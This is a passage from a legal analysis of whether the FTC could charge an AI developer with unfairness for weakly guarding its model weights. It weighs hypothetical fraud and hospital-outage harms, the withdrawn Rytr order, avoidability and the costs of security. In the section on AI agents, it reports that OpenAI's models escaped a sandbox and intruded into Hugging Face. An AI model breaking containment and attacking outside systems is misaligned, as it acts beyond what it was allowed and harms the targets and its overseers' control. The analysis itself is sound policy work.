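A harm can count even if it occurs after the head start ends. In the outage case, the foreign state might use the stolen model in the second month to find a flaw in hospital software, install a hidden way in, and wait a year before shutting the hospitals down. The attack would still result from the theft. But the Commission would need to know when the state found the flaw, because by the eighth month the state could have found it with a free model.

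The head start is also very short compared with litigation. Nearly five years passed between the Commission's complaint against LabMD and the appeals court's decision. Even a seven-month head start would probably end before an administrative judge heard the evidence. By then the stolen copy would pose little additional danger, so an order against the developer would have to rest on past injuries or on the risk that someone would steal its next model.

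### The Rytr order and why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission has reversed itself once on whether an AI company is responsible for what other people might do with its product. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 tools, for things like emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool drafted customer reviews after the user entered a product name or a few keywords and chose a tone. Users could generate unlimited drafts for $29 a month.

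In a complaint published in September 2024, the Commission alleged that the drafts often contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, so anyone who posted one unchanged would almost certainly be posting a false review. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. The Commission charged Rytr with unfairness for offering the tool, and with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, an old theory that covers companies that equip others to mislead consumers. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews, according to Inside Privacy.

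Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, attacked the deception charge. He wrote that people can misuse almost any technology, and that the majority's theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold the recorder's maker responsible for customers who copied television programmes illegally, because the machine also had substantial lawful uses. In his view, a company that supplies a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. He gave the example of a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to a seller and did nothing when it learned that the seller was using the name to deceive buyers.

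Ferguson left the unfairness charge to his colleague. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, pointed out that the Commission had no evidence that anyone had posted a single draft. She reasoned that if injury was likely, the Commission should have been able to give at least one example in its complaint of a false review that had reached consumers. She also thought the majority had ignored the value of a tool that helps honest customers write reviews.

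Ferguson was chairman by July 2025, when the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for the Commission to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the Commission voted 2–0 to withdraw the Rytr order. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission largely adopted the two dissents and found that the complaint had not alleged facts showing that injury was likely or properly weighed the tool's benefits. Christopher Mufarrige, head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the FTC announcement that it was inconsistent with the law to condemn a technology because someone "potentially" could misuse it.

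### Whether Rytr protects a careless developer

A developer accused of poorly securing its weights would quote Mufarrige and both dissents. It would argue that an AI model is a tool with many lawful uses and that the developer did not choose what the thief did with it.

But Rytr had sold its tool to the people who might misuse it, and the Commission's order took the tool away from everyone. The sample charge concerns how the developer protects the model's weights, not the model itself or how the developer sells it, and the sample order would let every paying customer keep using the model. Although a model's lawful uses are a good reason to offer it to the public, they don't justify letting 900 employees copy the weights.

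Ferguson's knowledge requirement also matters less here because it is part of the theory of means and instrumentalities, which concerns what a company supplies to others. Reed Smith, a law firm, reads the 2025 order as limiting that theory to companies that supply deceptive marketing material, supply an inherently deceptive product, or know or should know that their customer will break the law. A developer that loses its weights to a thief has done none of these, so the Commission should leave the theory out of its complaint. The order rejected the separate unfairness charge without stating that the Commission must prove knowledge.

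The developer might argue, more subtly, that if it could lawfully have given its weights to the whole world, it is odd to call losing them to one thief unfair. Rytr's reasoning does seem to protect the publishers of open-weight models, who offer everyone a tool with lawful uses and usually don't know who will misuse it. The argument has some appeal, but publication also gives the model to honest users and to people defending their own systems, as when Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack on it in July 2026. A secret theft helps only the thief and whoever the thief shares the weights with. The Rytr order also did not decide that a developer may publish any model, however dangerous.

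Holyoak's demand for proof is a more serious obstacle. Before a theft, the Commission would be in much the same position as it was with Rytr, able to give a plausible account of what someone might do but no example of it happening. It could show that poor security has led to thefts of other valuable data, but nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's weights. After the theft in the fraud case, the Commission could point to victims losing an extra $1.5 billion a month, which would largely answer her objection.

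The withdrawal of the order does not bind a court. Rytr consented to it, so nobody had a reason to appeal, and a future Commission could take a different view. But for now it is the clearest evidence of what Ferguson's Commission would want to see before voting for a complaint.

### Ferguson on AI agents

Ferguson has since taken a firmer line on developers' responsibility. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an October 2026 column by Zweifel-Keegan, links this change to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson spoke about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He objected to describing them as people because he thought companies were doing so to avoid liability for results they had caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what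 to do about the tool. He did not think it was time for new laws and preferred to enforce the existing ones.

If responsibility falls on whoever gives a tool its instructions, the thief is responsible for a stolen model. A developer could fairly say that Ferguson's remark was about companies that run their own agents. But OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face. It had failed to keep them in a secure sandbox, which is much closer to leaving weights where a thief can copy them. The Commission regarded Rytr's tool as merely a potential misuse of technology, but its willingness to investigate OpenAI's failure suggests that it views poor containment differently.

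Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed records of who authorised an agent's task and what limits they set. Similar records for the weights would show who copied them and whether anyone approved it. The Commission would need that evidence to prove the first link in its causal chain.

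## Whether the public could have avoided the harm

The Commission must also show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. In the fraud and outage cases, this looks like the easiest condition to meet. A pensioner who never buys a developer's product still cannot stop criminals from using its stolen model to defraud her.

The developer's lawyers would still argue that the public could have avoided the harm. When the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Commission's order against Orkin in 1988, it recognised two ways of avoiding an injury. Consumers can act beforehand, if they have reason to expect the harm and the means to prevent it, or limit the damage afterwards, if they know how.

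### Patching, fraud alerts, insurance and lawsuits

Installing software updates takes little effort, and a judge might well expect ordinary people to do it. But an update helps only once the software's maker knows about the flaw, and a model that is good at hacking may find flaws that nobody else has found. Many frauds don't involve a software flaw, such as a phone call in which a criminal imitates a grandson's voice and asks for bail money. In the outage case, the hospitals' own staff maintain the software, and a patient in an ambulance cannot check whether it is up to date.

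The hospitals have a weaker argument than their patients. If a hospital had ignored a critical update for six months, the developer could fairly say that the hospital might have avoided its own repair costs. The hospital's delay would not count against the patients, because Congress asked what "consumers themselves" could avoid. Likewise, the fact that a bank might have blocked a suspicious transfer does not count against a customer who could not make it do so. A complaint should therefore deal with individuals and organisations separately on this condition too.

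Americans can freeze their credit files or place fraud alerts on them for free. Either step makes it harder for a thief to open an account in someone else's name, but neither stops a caller from persuading someone to send money from an existing account. If freezes would have prevented a fifth of the losses in the fraud case, $3.6 billion of the $4.5 billion in losses from a three-month head start would remain. The argument that people could have avoided the harm would then reduce the injury but not defeat the charge.

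People also need a reason to take precautions. If the developer hid the theft or never noticed it, the public could no more have avoided the harm than the tractor owners in International Harvester, whom nobody had warned. A prompt announcement would help the developer's case only a little, because people who hear that criminals have a powerful AI model know only to be careful, whereas a farmer who reads a warning about fuel geysering knows to leave the fuel cap alone while the engine is hot.

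Insurance pays for a loss without preventing it, and the premium is itself a cost consumers bear because of the risk. Life insurance might support the families of the 30 patients in the outage case, but it would not have let the patients avoid their deaths.

In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that private lawsuits and expert product tests may be too expensive to be practicable ways for individuals to avoid injury. Someone who lost $3,000 to fraud could hardly afford to prove that the fraudster used the stolen model and that better security would have prevented the theft of its weights. Victims could share the expense in a class action, but they would still face negligence law's usual bar on recovering purely financial losses. The developer would be relying on that bar to defeat the lawsuits it had told the Commission victims should bring.

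Another example in the letter shows why a legal right may be of little practical use. When a lender repossessed a car and sold it for more than the borrower owed, the law in 49 states required the lender to refund the difference. Some lenders kept the money, and the FTC observed that borrowers had no practical way to discover that they were owed a refund. A fraud victim who cannot tell which model the caller used has the same problem.

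The FTC's point about expense is less persuasive in the outage case, where a family's claim could be large enough to attract a good lawyer. But a family that sues after a death can no longer avoid the harm.

### The objection from pollution

The developer's better argument is that the Commission's answers would apply to too many cases. The fraud victims could not avoid the harm because they had no control over the developer's security, but anyone whom a business harms from a distance can make a similar claim. A family downwind of a smelter, for example, cannot escape the smoke except by moving.

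Economists call harm that a business imposes on outsiders an externality, and most industries produce some. If harm to bystanders always counts as unavoidable, the avoidability condition excludes only injuries to people who had some choice. The Commission could then treat pollution, noise or traffic as unfair whenever the harm was substantial and outweighed the benefits. Pertschuk would have been right about the law when he suggested that unfairness might reach polluters, a suggestion that did the agency much political damage.

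On the market-choice reading, this cannot be what Congress meant. Beales says the main purpose of the unfairness test is to protect consumers' ability to make informed choices. Someone might want to ban fast food and fast cars, to use his examples, on the grounds that they do more harm than good. The avoidability condition stops the Commission from banning them, because people who know the risks have chosen to accept them. He argues that Congress should be the one to overrule that choice, if anyone does.

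Beales also thinks the condition limits the Commission to cases where a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to consumers' decisions. The FTC's examples in 1980 included sellers who withheld information about a product's performance or promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Neither a smelter nor a developer that leaves its weights unguarded interferes with anyone's purchase.

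Averitt (2024), in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement*, goes further and would require the Commission to prove harm to consumers' decision-making as a separate element, in addition to an unavoidable injury. He denies that unfairness is a "general interest-balancing power to do good". *Consumer Sovereignty* (1997), an academic account of the same theory, cautions that "Not every market failure is or should be illegal." Pollution is the textbook example of a market failure.

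Herrine reads the condition more broadly. He agrees that it protects people's choices, because a consumer who could easily have refused something may not have minded it. But he treats avoidability as a matter of degree that depends on people's real options and on what it is fair to expect of them. If a shop's staff shout homophobic abuse, he would not expect gay customers to avoid the injury by shopping elsewhere, even if every other shop in the area is polite and the abusive shop has not hidden anything or obstructed a purchase.

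Herrine's theory does not fit bystanders especially well either. He wants the Commission to stop businesses from dominating consumers, but a careless developer has no particular power over bystanders it has never heard of. Van Loo (2022), in *The Public Stakes of Consumer Law*, finds the usual view of the field too narrow, but he too says consumer law most immediately concerns transactions between people and companies. The Commission can use Herrine's reading of the avoidability condition without adopting the rest of his theory.

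### What the text and the decisions support

The statutory wording favours the broader reading. It requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and it does not mention sellers, purchases or obstacles to choice. Someone who had no way to avoid an injury meets that condition on any ordinary understanding of it.

The FTC's 1980 letter discusses markets and choice at length, but the FTC wrote only that "Most" of its unfairness matters involved an obstructed decision. Averitt's draft repeats that sentence almost word for word but leaves out "Most". In the next sentence, the FTC referred to a seller who "creates or takes advantage of" an obstacle, and Averitt keeps only "creates". He can propose a narrower policy, but his depends on these changes to the FTC's wording.

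The developer's best evidence is a footnote in the letter, where the FTC explained that cases based on public policy could reach a "wider range of consumer injuries than just those associated with impaired consumer choice". This implies that its other cases involved impaired choice. In 1994 Congress barred the FTC from using public policy as a primary basis for finding a practice unfair, so a developer could argue that the FTC can no longer reach the wider range of injuries.

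That argument is clever, but it relies heavily on a footnote that Congress did not enact. It also conflicts with another part of the letter, where the FTC cited the razor blades that might have reached small children as an example of a risk to health and safety. The FTC did not rely on public policy to include that example, even though nobody had impaired those children's choice as shoppers.

The courts have rejected the narrowest version of the market-choice reading. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a Commission rule that stopped consumer lenders from taking a claim over a borrower's furniture, linen and kitchenware, or an advance right to the borrower's wages. The lenders argued that an injury was unavoidable only if the seller had used deception or coercion or had withheld important information. The court declined to impose that limit. It accepted the Commission's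 findings that borrowers could not realistically bargain over standard terms and that they usually defaulted because of events beyond their control, such as losing a job. Herrine notes that only the dissenting judge tried to hold the agency to something like the market-choice reading.

Even so, the D.C. Circuit described the lenders as exploiting an obstacle to free choice, and the injured people were the lenders' own customers. The decision establishes that a seller need not have created the obstacle, but it does not decide whether an obstacle is required. The Qchex case gives the Commission more support, because the Ninth Circuit found the injury unavoidable for account holders who had never chosen to deal with the website.

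One of Beales's own examples is hard to reconcile with a strict market-choice reading. In 2003 the Commission sued Brian Westby, who advertised an adult website by sending bulk email with other people's addresses in the "from" line. Thousands of undeliverable messages bounced back to those people, along with hundreds of angry replies. They had not bought anything from Westby or believed anything he wrote, so a deception charge could not help them. Beales calls them "innocent bystanders" and writes that unfairness "easily reaches the problem", because nobody with an email account could anticipate this or guard against it.

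His reasoning would apply equally to a stolen model. A developer could point out that its own failure was careless, while Westby chose to misuse the addresses. That difference concerns the defendant's conduct and its link to the harm, not what the victims could have done.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023), however, a federal trial court in Texas stopped the CFPB from treating discrimination as an unfair practice under a nearly identical test. The judge contrasted discrimination with protecting the "sovereignty of individual consumer choice". He also applied the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency needs very clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Herrine calls the reasoning confused because Congress chose a broad word so that agencies could deal with new kinds of wrongdoing. The ruling carries limited weight because it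 is a trial court's decision about another agency, but it suggests that some judges would resist an ambitious use of "unfair".

On balance, the statute's text and the decided cases support the Commission. If a person never had a choice, the harm was not reasonably avoidable, even if no one obstructed a purchase.

### The aerosol petition

The Commission once had a chance to act on a harm that nobody could avoid, the damage to the ozone layer from fluorocarbons in aerosol cans. Giving up hairspray barely protected a person, because everyone else's cans did the same damage. The feared effects included more skin cancer, an aggregate harm even though nobody could tell which cases aerosols had caused.

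On 13 January 1977 the Commission's acting secretary, John F. Dugan, wrote to the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health that the Commission had turned down a petition for a disclosure rule and was leaving the subject to bodies with "more appropriate expertise or jurisdiction". It had similarly refused in 1973 to use its subpoena powers to collect complaints about cosmetics for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

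Other agencies did act, though the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, had refused in July 1975 to ban the propellants. After the National Academy of Sciences confirmed in September 1976 that they affected the ozone layer, the CPSC granted a petition to begin work on a ban, finding that some fluorocarbon propellants appeared to present "an unreasonable risk of injury to consumers" by destroying ozone. In April 1977 the FDA ordered warning labels on aerosols containing food, drugs or cosmetics. A month later, the three agencies responsible for aerosols proposed to phase out non-essential uses of the propellants by April 1979. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the CPSC's part of the work because a new law on toxic substances gave it broader powers.

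The FTC's refusal therefore looks sensible. Labels might have persuaded some shoppers to switch, but protecting people who did not buy aerosols required a ban, which the other agencies were better placed to impose. The CPSC's finding also shows that a federal agency could regard ozone loss as an injury to consumers, although the CPSC was applying its own statute, not the FTC Act.

When the FTC explained its refusal, it did not claim that it lacked the power to write the rule. But requiring sellers to disclose what is in a product is routine for the FTC, so the episode is only weak evidence that it could order a factory to cut its emissions. The FTC also mentioned the refusal while discussing when public policy alone could support a case, which Congress no longer allows.

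A critic of the broader reading would add that a later Commission need not show the same restraint as an earlier one. Pertschuk made his remark about polluters to a meeting of law professors in December 1977, eleven months after Dugan's letter.

### What keeps the test away from pollution

The critic is right that good judgment is not a legal limit. The word "consumers" is a better safeguard, because people who breathe a smelter's smoke are mostly not hurt as buyers or users of anything. If most pollution cases fail for lack of injured consumers, the avoidability condition does not have to exclude pollution.

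The line is not perfect. A chemical plant that poisons a town's tap water injures people as users of a water supply, and they cannot reasonably avoid drinking the water before they know it is poisoned. The FTC could plausibly argue that this was unfair. But Congress has written detailed laws on water pollution and given most of the work to the EPA, so a court would probably doubt that Congress also meant the FTC to regulate it through the general word "unfair." The court could readily rely on the major-questions doctrine to reject the FTC's argument.

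A developer would raise the same doctrine against a case about model weights. The doctrine would have less force in such a case, because the Commission has brought cases over weak data security for more than twenty years, and an order limiting who can copy one company's files goes only modestly beyond them. A rule prescribing security for every frontier developer would be more vulnerable to that challenge.

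The Commission would also have to decide, as it did with aerosols, whether it was the right agency to act. In the fraud case, it has as much relevant expertise as any other agency. It would have more reason to defer to health agencies in the outage case, and to defence and intelligence agencies in the silent case, though that case fails before reaching the avoidability condition.

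## Weighing the cost of better security against the harm

Even an unavoidable injury does not make a practice unfair if the practice's benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the harm. Light security saves money and lets researchers work faster, because they can reach the weights directly instead of needing permission for every copy. The fraud case could therefore meet every other condition and still fail this one, depending on how long the head start lasts.

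### What the Commission has to compare

The FTC would be challenging weak security, so only the benefits of weak security count against the harm. The model's value to customers does not count, because they would have the model with or without better security. The thief's gains do not count either. If they did, fraud could never be harmful on balance, because the criminal gains whatever the victim loses.

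Subsection (n) also limits the benefits to those for consumers or competition. If the developer skips the $400 million upgrade and passes half the saving on in lower prices, a strict reader would count the $200 million that consumers save and ignore what the shareholders keep. Judge Ambro's account of the test in *Wyndham* supports the strict reading because it compares the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers.

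But in 1980 the FTC promised to consider a remedy's costs to the company as well, so a cautious lawyer would count the full $400 million. The lawyer should then also count the company's savings. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business, cutting the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points saves it $200 million a year on average, which reduces the upgrade's net cost to $200 million. The Commission can subtract this saving from the cost of the remedy, even though it cannot claim the lost business as consumer injury.

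A developer that counted only its own losses would reject this upgrade, because it would spend $400 million to save $200 million. Nevo argues that the market will not produce enough security, partly because AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a breach could do. He adds that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not.

The FTC dealt with a similar problem in its Holder Rule of 1975, which let people who had bought defective goods on credit raise their complaints against the lender as well as the seller. The FTC expected the rule to lower costs overall because lenders would have a reason to avoid financing bad sellers. An order on model weights would likewise give the developer a reason to care about losses that fall on other people.

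The fair comparison is between the yearly cost of a security upgrade and the yearly loss it prevents on average. After a theft has cost consumers $4.5 billion, a $400 million upgrade looks like a bargain, but the developer would have had to pay for it every year to guard against something that would probably not happen. Beales and Muris (2015), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, complained that the Commission was "moving toward strict liability for data breaches", which would mean blaming a company for a breach however careful it had been. Judging security by the losses from a theft that did occur would have much the same effect.

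### The sum in the fraud case

The upgrade cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If a theft would do harm *H*, the upgrade prevents an average loss of 0.04 × *H* a year, so it pays for itself when

0.04 × *H* ≥ $400 million, or *H* ≥ $10 billion.

Judges know this reasoning from negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

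At $1.5 billion a month, the fraud losses reach $10 billion after about 6.7 months.

| Head start | Extra fraud losses after a theft | Average loss prevented each year | Compared with the $400 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.5 billion | $60 million | $340 million short |
| 3 months | $4.5 billion | $180 million | $220 million short |
| 6.7 months | $10 billion | $400 million | Even |
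| 9 months | $13.5 billion | $540 million | $140 million ahead |

Under the figures assumed earlier, a thief who takes a model on the day it goes on sale gains a head start of about three months, and the Commission loses because the harm is less than the cost of better security. If the theft happens four months before release, the head start grows to about seven months and the harm exceeds the cost by $20 million a year. The Commission should therefore build its case around the developer's unreleased models.

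A margin of $20 million would be easy to dispute. If the upgrade cut the chance of theft only to 3%, a theft would have to do $20 billion of harm to justify it. Nobody can check these percentages against a record of past thefts, because no developer has confirmed a theft. Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, said that the Commission should use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices only where a company has undermined consumers' choices or where "empirical evidence" satisfies the balancing test. He was speaking for himself, but he runs the bureau that would bring the case. Victims who never dealt with the developer made no choice that it could have undermined, so he would probably want strong evidence on costs and benefits.

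The Commission can strengthen its case by dividing the security upgrade into parts. Suppose that hardware keys, a ban on laptop copies and a second person's approval for each full copy together cost $20 million a year and cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3%. They would be worthwhile if a theft did $1 billion of harm, a total reached in 20 days in the fraud case. The other $380 million would cut the chance by another two percentage points and pay off only if the head start lasted more than a year. A complaint limited to the cheaper measures would easily pass the cost-benefit test.

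However, the Commission could have trouble proving causation in that complaint. The cheap measures would prevent only two in five thefts, so the Commission would need logs to show that the thief used a route those measures would have closed.

### What better security really costs

The $400 million figure is invented, and developers have published little about what they spend on security. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had adopted the safeguards it calls ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These include protections for the weights, though not against the best state hackers. Anthropic did not give an amount, but its statement would still help the Commission in the fraud case, because another frontier developer would find it hard to argue that the same level of security was ruinously expensive.

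Protecting weights against states costs far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that closing the industry's security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Nevo estimated that full-scale data centres at RAND's level 5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. If they cost $30 billion over ten years and removed the entire 5% risk, a theft would have to cause $60 billion of harm to justify the expense. Nevo wants the government to own these facilities, which is another reason not to expect a single company to pay for them.

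Slower research may be a greater burden than the equipment bill. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for stopping attacks with budgets of up to $1 billion. The requirements would cut the developer's research network off from the internet and keep the weights in isolated enclaves inside it. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in an enclave, because all code would first have to be tested and signed. Large data transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

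In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that AI companies would face "prohibitive productivity costs" if they compartmentalised information as strictly as secret government programmes do. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to remote data centres, and thought government security clearances took too long for the industry.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post giving his own views, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that the company expected it might well have models within two years that needed protection from state-backed programmes. He saw no plausible way to protect them in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He also worried that Anthropic's focus on weights, and on limiting how much data could leave its network,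 had drawn effort away from duller improvements to its general security. An FTC order that covered only the weights could divert effort in the same way.

A judge should treat Karnofsky's forecast with some caution because his employer would have to pay for stronger security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with people who think that keeping AI systems from state hackers is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts that it is very hard, but considers the weights a good thing to protect. The two hold similar views on cheaper measures, since Karnofsky called the limits on outgoing data "a pretty good bet".

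A figure from the power industry gives a rough cost for delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that starting a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, delaying a gigawatt of computing by one month for security work would cost over $400 million, as much as the upgrade costs in a year.

Consumers also lose when a useful product arrives late, and this loss counts even under the strict reading of subsection (n). Suppose the upgrade delayed each year's new model by a month, and the delay cost customers $250 million in benefits. The total cost would rise to $650 million a year, and the head start would have to last almost 11 months to justify it. A developer that wants this loss counted should have to show which measures cause the delay. Banning interactive work near the weights would probably slow researchers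 a lot, while asking a second person to approve a full copy would hardly slow them.

### What thirty deaths are worth

US agencies put a money value on reducing the risk of death, using studies of what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If workers want an extra $1,370 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed, 10,000 workers would receive a total of $13.7 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses this figure, in 2024 prices, as its value of a statistical life.

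At that value, the 30 deaths in the outage case come to $411 million. The upgrade only makes those deaths less likely, so it prevents an average loss of about $16 million a year, or 4% of its yearly cost. A theft would have to kill about 730 people for deaths alone to justify the upgrade.

The upgrade saves an average of 1.2 lives a year for $400 million, or about $333 million per life. A hospital or a road-safety agency could save many more people with that money. Some judges would still dislike weighing deaths against money at all.

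The Commission can add other losses. Scripps Health, which has five hospital campuses in San Diego, lost about $113 million in a 2021 ransomware attack. At the same rate, an attack on 50 hospitals would cost them about $1.1 billion. Most of Scripps's loss was revenue, which overstates the harm to patients and insurers because they did not pay for treatment that never took place. Even counting the full $1.1 billion, the harm in the outage case totals about $1.5 billion, and the upgrade prevents an average of $62 million a year.

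The outage case involves the most serious injuries, but it fails when weighed against a $400 million upgrade. It could still pass against a cheaper measure that works against states. Its losses could also be added to a fraud case that falls slightly short. With a six-month head start, the upgrade prevents an average of $360 million a year in fraud, and adding the outage losses brings the total to $422 million, which exceeds the upgrade's cost. The Commission would then have to show that one theft was likely to lead to both the fraud and the outages, for example because criminals would sell a copy of the weights to the foreign state.

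### The silent case and small chances of catastrophe

In the silent case, the answer depends entirely on the harm assigned to something nobody has observed. An expert for the Commission might start with a war over Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 would cost the world about $10 trillion. If the theft made the war more likely by one chance in a thousand, the expected harm would be $10 billion, equal to the cost of the upgrade. If the theft added only one chance in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $1 billion, a tenth of the upgrade's cost. A judge could not determine from any test of the model which figure was closer. Much of the $10 trillion would also fall on people and governments who are not consumers under the test.

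A catastrophe that kills people directly is easier to include in the cost-benefit calculation. Suppose someone used a stolen model to start an epidemic that killed a million Americans. If each life is valued at $13.7 million, the loss would be $13.7 trillion, and the upgrade would pay for itself if a theft had at least a 1-in-1,370 chance of leading to that epidemic. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, so it may be a poor guide to a disaster on this scale. A lower value would raise the required chance, but the chance would still be small.

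Ignoring small chances of catastrophe would be a mistake, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad on average as a thousand certain deaths. But almost any precaution would seem justified if an expert could multiply a huge loss by a guessed probability. The developer's expert could use the same method to argue, with no better evidence than the Commission's, that slower research has a 1-in-1,000 chance of delaying a medical advance worth $10 trillion.

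The Department of Homeland Security often avoids the guess by calculating how many attacks a security rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. A judge could use the 1-in-1,370 figure the same way, asking whether the evidence makes a chance that large believable. Tests of how much the model helps novices would be useful evidence, but a general warning that AI could be catastrophic would not. The unfairness test would still require the epidemic to be "likely", which a 1-in-1,370 chance almost certainly is not.

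### The argument from open release

American developers can lawfully publish their models' weights, and officials of both parties have encouraged them to. That encouragement strengthens the argument, already raised in connection with Rytr, that a developer cannot be acting unfairly when it loses weights to one thief if it could lawfully have published them.

The Commission's own staff once supplied much of the material for this argument. The agency's Office of Technology published a post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, on 10 July 2024, according to the footnotes in TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024). The AI Alliance, an industry group that favours open models, quotes the post's conclusion that open-weights models could "drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice, and generally benefit the public". Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, quotes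 the staff's warning that cheaper access could also expose consumers to "spam, scams, and other harmful uses".

Khan, then the Commission's chair, said in San Francisco two weeks later that open-weight models had "tremendous potential" to promote competition, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024). But the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called the effect on competition uncertain that year.

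The Commission removed the staff post in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which cited a report in *Wired*. Gizmodo asked why but got only an automatic reply because of the government shutdown. The removal probably does not mean that the government has turned against open models, since the White House had encouraged them in its AI Action Plan two months earlier. The post never bound the Commission, and a developer could still quote it as evidence of the benefits of publication.

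Those benefits are the main weakness in the argument. Suppose publishing a model would bring consumers and competing businesses $20 billion in benefits and lead to $12 billion in fraud. Publication would harm the fraud victims but do more good than harm overall. Now suppose the developer keeps the model secret but guards it badly, and a theft would lead to the same $12 billion in fraud. The upgrade would cost $400 million and prevent an average loss of $480 million a year, so going without it does more harm than good. The developer could therefore be acting unfairly by failing to protect a model that it could lawfully publish.

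Who chose the release also matters, because a developer that publishes its own weights can prepare first. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, keep hazardous material out of the training data, or wait until software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen weights carry similar risks to open ones but may lack any of these mitigations, and that a thief does not face the legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful. Subsection (n) does not mention choice, however, so this point helps the Commission only where the developer would have taken such steps. A developer that would have published without them could fairly say that the theft made little difference.

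The argument from open release also depends on how capable the model is. If the head start is zero, the developer is right that the theft does no extra harm. If the stolen model is slightly better than the free ones and not especially dangerous, the harm may be too small to justify much spending on security. The argument is weakest for a model that the developer has classified as too dangerous to publish. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and restrict the availability of weights "if warranted", which would allow restrictions on such models. Most companies keep their weights secret to make money, so secrecy alone is not evidence of danger, and the Commission would need the developer's own safety assessments.

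The unfairness test can also apply to publishing a model. Jung, who supports open models, argued that the Commission should apply its existing powers to them, including unfairness, in preference to new state laws. The Commission could try to stop a developer from publishing a very dangerous model if publication would do more harm than good. The developer could cite the FTC's 1980 promise to reconsider a charge when public policy allows the practice. The AI Action Plan would support that defense because it encourages companies to share their models, but it does not thereby endorse leaving secret models unguarded.

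The Commission's reply is weaker if the thief publishes the weights online. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. Honest users could then download it too, as many researchers did after the 2023 leak of LLaMA. The Commission could say that their useful work is a benefit of the theft and does not count, but a judge might find it odd to exclude that work while counting every fraud committed with the leaked model.

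A developer under an order could also avoid paying $400 million a year to guard a model by publishing it, which would leave nothing to steal. In the fraud case, criminals would then be certain to get the model, instead of having a 5% chance each year. To prevent publication, the Commission would have to bring a separate case, in which the developer could count all the benefits to consumers and competition that it could not count when defending weak security.

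## National-security law and policy as evidence of injury

When costs and harms are nearly equal, as in the fraud case with a seven-month head start, the Commission will want to show that others in government also take the danger seriously. State legislators, members of Congress and White House officials have warned about the misuse or theft of frontier AI. Under subsection (n), the Commission may consider "established public policies" along with its other evidence, but it may not make them a "primary basis" for finding a practice unfair.

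### What policy can prove

In its 1980 letter, the FTC gave an example of using policy as extra evidence of injury. It had cited First Amendment decisions about consumers' right to receive information to confirm that advertising restrictions tend to harm consumers. It also used policy to help decide how much weight to give particular costs and benefits.

Less often, the Commission relied on policy instead of proof of injury. It once acted against a mail-order firm that sued customers over unpaid bills in courts they could not easily reach. The Commission found this unfair by analogy to the constitutional right to due process, and did not need to prove separately what the customers had lost. Since 1994 it would have to prove those losses, which should not be hard if many customers lost their cases by default because they couldn't attend.

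Congress did not define "primary". A workable test is to set the policies aside and ask whether the remaining evidence could still support a finding of unfairness. In the fraud case it could, because the victims have lost billions of dollars. In the silent case, the only remaining evidence would be the theft and a foreign state's intentions.

A lawyer with a weak case might quote the FTC's remark that policy matters more when "objective evidence of consumer injury is difficult to obtain". The remark helps with a danger like an engineered epidemic, which would harm real people but has few past examples to study. It helps much less in the silent case, where the difficulty is that the known harm does not fall on consumers. The FTC also wrote the remark when policy could still be the sole basis for a case.

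### What makes a policy established

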